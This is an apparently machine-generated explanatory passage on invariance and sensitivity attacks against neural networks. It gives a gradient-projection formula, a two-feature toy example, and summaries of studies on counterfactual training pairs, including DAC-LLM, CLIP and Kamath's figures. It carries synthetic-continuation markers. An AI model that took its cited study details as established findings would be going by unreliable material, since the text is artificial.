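v = ∇O − (∇N · ∇O) ∇N / ‖∇N‖²

A small step along v changes the oracle's output but not the network's, so it is an invariance attack. Swapping N and O gives a sensitivity attack. If the gradients are equal, both directions are zero, so there is no tradeoff.

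Suppose an input has two numbers, one for meaning and one for style. The oracle's output depends only on meaning, so ∇O = (1, 0), while the network's depends equally on both, so ∇N = (1, 1). Then v = (0.5, −0.5). Adding v to the input raises the oracle's output by 0.5 and leaves the network's unchanged, because the change in style cancels the change in meaning. The sensitivity attack is (0, 1), which changes only the style.

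A pair that differs only in style trains the network to ignore the second number, but a network can also pass by ignoring both. A pair that differs in meaning requires the network to respond to the first number but doesn't constrain its response to the second. Real edits can add a third number, a trace of the editing itself. If every edited example has a new meaning, the trace predicts the label perfectly, and the network can rely on it, as DAC-LLM seems to have done. If half of the edits preserve the meaning, the trace no longer helps predict the label.

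This works only if each training edit is identified as changing the meaning or preserving it. Rauter and colleagues got that information from people, Chen and colleagues from a dictionary, and the studies of captions and reward models mostly from rules or language models. The successful methods then gave different labels, embeddings or scores to inputs whose meaning had changed. The labels an algorithm assigned to digits did the reverse, and they were the only ones in these experiments to damage both kinds of robustness in an adversarially trained network.

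The pairs also constrain the network only for the kinds of change they contain. When Kamath and colleagues trained CLIP on both hard positives and hard negatives but used only replacements, its brittleness on swaps rose from 21.7% before the training to 26.5% after it.
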